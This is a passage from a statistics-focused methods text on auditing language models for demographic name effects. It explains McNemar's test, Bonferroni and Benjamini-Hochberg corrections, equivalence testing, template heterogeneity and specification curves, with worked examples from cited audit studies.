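### Testing yes-or-no decisions

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two versions of a profile receive different decisions. If b pairs favour group A and c pairs favour group B, the statistic is:

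(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names make no difference, a pair that receives different decisions is equally likely to favour either group, and McNemar's statistic with continuity correction exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs receive matching decisions, 60 favour group A and 40 favour group B. The statistic is (60 − 40 − 1)²/(60 + 40), or 3.61, just short of significance at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues found 953 and 443 differing pairs with GPT-3.5, which gives a statistic of about 186.

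Very small audits cannot produce a significant result. An exact version of the test treats each pair with different outcomes as a coin toss. If there are four such pairs and all favour the same group, the two-sided p-value is 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six.

The test also assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, and the model might treat all four alike, so they resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times and recalculated the gap. This gave an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5. Their method treats the advertisements as a sample but not the names, which recur across thousands of advertisements. An auditor who wants to generalise to other names needs to resample the names too, or average the decisions for each name and compare those averages.

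### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of many groups, models and decisions will produce some significant results by chance. If 20 independent comparisons have no true gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 14 models in the racial audit by Gao and colleagues, the threshold becomes 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The results for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) are then no longer significant.

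The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of making even one. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons, and counts as significant every result up to the last one that passes. Grok has the ninth smallest p-value, so its threshold is 0.032 and it passes. Gemini is tenth, with a threshold of 0.036, and fails. The two methods give different answers on whether Grok favours Black names, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

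The choice of which comparisons to correct together matters as much as the correction method. In the Chilean study, Llama's preference for elite surnames in academic selections had a p-value of 0.0099, the smallest of 32 comparisons across eight models and four settings. Correction raised it to 0.316. In the larger part of their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction across all of them, but a few did after correction within a single model, and these favoured Black patients. Correcting within one model is appropriate for a hospital that wants to know about the model it uses, while correcting across all of them guards against picking out the most striking result from a large study.

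### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin the auditor chose in advance. A model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin, as five models did in the Chilean study. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end of the margin separately, with a 5% error rate at each.

The following examples use a margin of 0.05 points in either direction.

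| Estimated gap | SE | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No significant gap, and any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.08 | Inconclusive |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | A significant gap, but smaller than the margin |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.10 | A significant gap, larger than the margin |

(In the third row, the interval ends at 0.046 before rounding, so it lies inside the margin.)

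The number of names also limits these tests. With five names per group and the values from the earlier calculation, the 90% interval extends at least 0.10 points on either side of the estimate, however many calls the auditor makes, so the audit could never show that the gap is below 0.05. An analysis that ignores variation between names could appear to show this, so the same error can lead an auditor to wrongly rule out a gap as well as to wrongly report one.

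A single study can establish equivalence for one output and not for another. Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings between groups was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. In 237 of 238 comparisons on cases written by clinicians, the difference was smaller than a quarter of a point. Their estimates for opioid decisions were too imprecise to establish equivalence. The analyses were exploratory, which makes the equivalence margin less convincing than one registered in advance.

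### Averages that hide opposite effects

If a model favours group A under one template and group B under another, the average gap can be zero even though the names affect decisions under both. Suppose an auditor tests five templates and finds gaps of +4, −3, +2, −4 and +1 points, each with a standard error of 1. The average gap is zero, and reporting only the average would suggest that the names have no effect.

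To test whether noise alone could explain this variation, the auditor subtracts the average gap from each gap, divides each difference by the standard error, squares the results and adds them up. Here the total is 16 + 9 + 4 + 16 + 1 = 46. If all five templates had the same true gap, the total would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The gap clearly depends on the template, so the auditor should report all five gaps. In the model of the score, this variation is the group-by-template interaction.

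Opposite effects can also cancel across profiles, as they did across occupations in the PNAS study of gender. McNemar's test misses this because b can still equal c. Detecting it requires a separate estimate for each type of job or, for single applications, repeated runs under both names.

### Specification curves

As well as templates, an auditor has to choose a list of names, an answer format and a rule for handling refusals, and each choice can affect the result. A specification is one complete set of these choices. A specification curve plots the gap estimated under every reasonable specification, from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each estimate marked underneath.

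Three templates, two name lists, two answer formats and two rules for refusals give 24 specifications. Suppose 12 estimates are negative and 12 are positive, and six of the positive ones are significant. An auditor who published only one of those six could report a convincing gap. If the specification curve shows that all the positive estimates use one name list and all the negative ones use the other, the direction of the gap depends on the names. The next step is then to find out how the lists differ, for example in rarity or social class.

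This freedom to choose is a practical problem in research that uses language models. Messing cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues in which changing the model or the prompt led to incorrect conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses tested. By choosing the configuration, a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects. The study used models to label text, so the percentages may not apply to audits of names.

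The estimates on a specification curve share much of the same data, so 20 positive results out of 24 are weaker evidence than 20 heads in 24 coin tosses. An auditor can allow for this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the names within each list and recalculating the whole curve. If shuffled labels often produce 20 or more estimates in the same direction, the agreement is not evidence of a group effect. A curve also does not reveal an error that every specification shares, such as using the same five names per group.

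### What a name effect leaves unexplained

An audit that passes all these checks shows that changing the names changed the model's output under the tested conditions, but not which property of the names was responsible. An auditor can rule out social class or token count only through the choice of names, not by making more calls or using better statistics afterwards.

The audit also cannot show where in training the effect arose. Two models that each give women an extra 0.08 points can produce identical results on every control in the table, even if one learned to favour women's names in pretraining and the other in post-training. Hoffstedde and colleagues interpret the advantage of women in Japanese résumés as a general property of how developers align current models, though they acknowledge that their design cannot establish the cause. They tested only finished models, and separating the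 two explanations also requires testing base models.

Providers can also update a model without changing its name, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, so the result of an earlier audit, and even its instability floor, may no longer apply to the system an employer is using.
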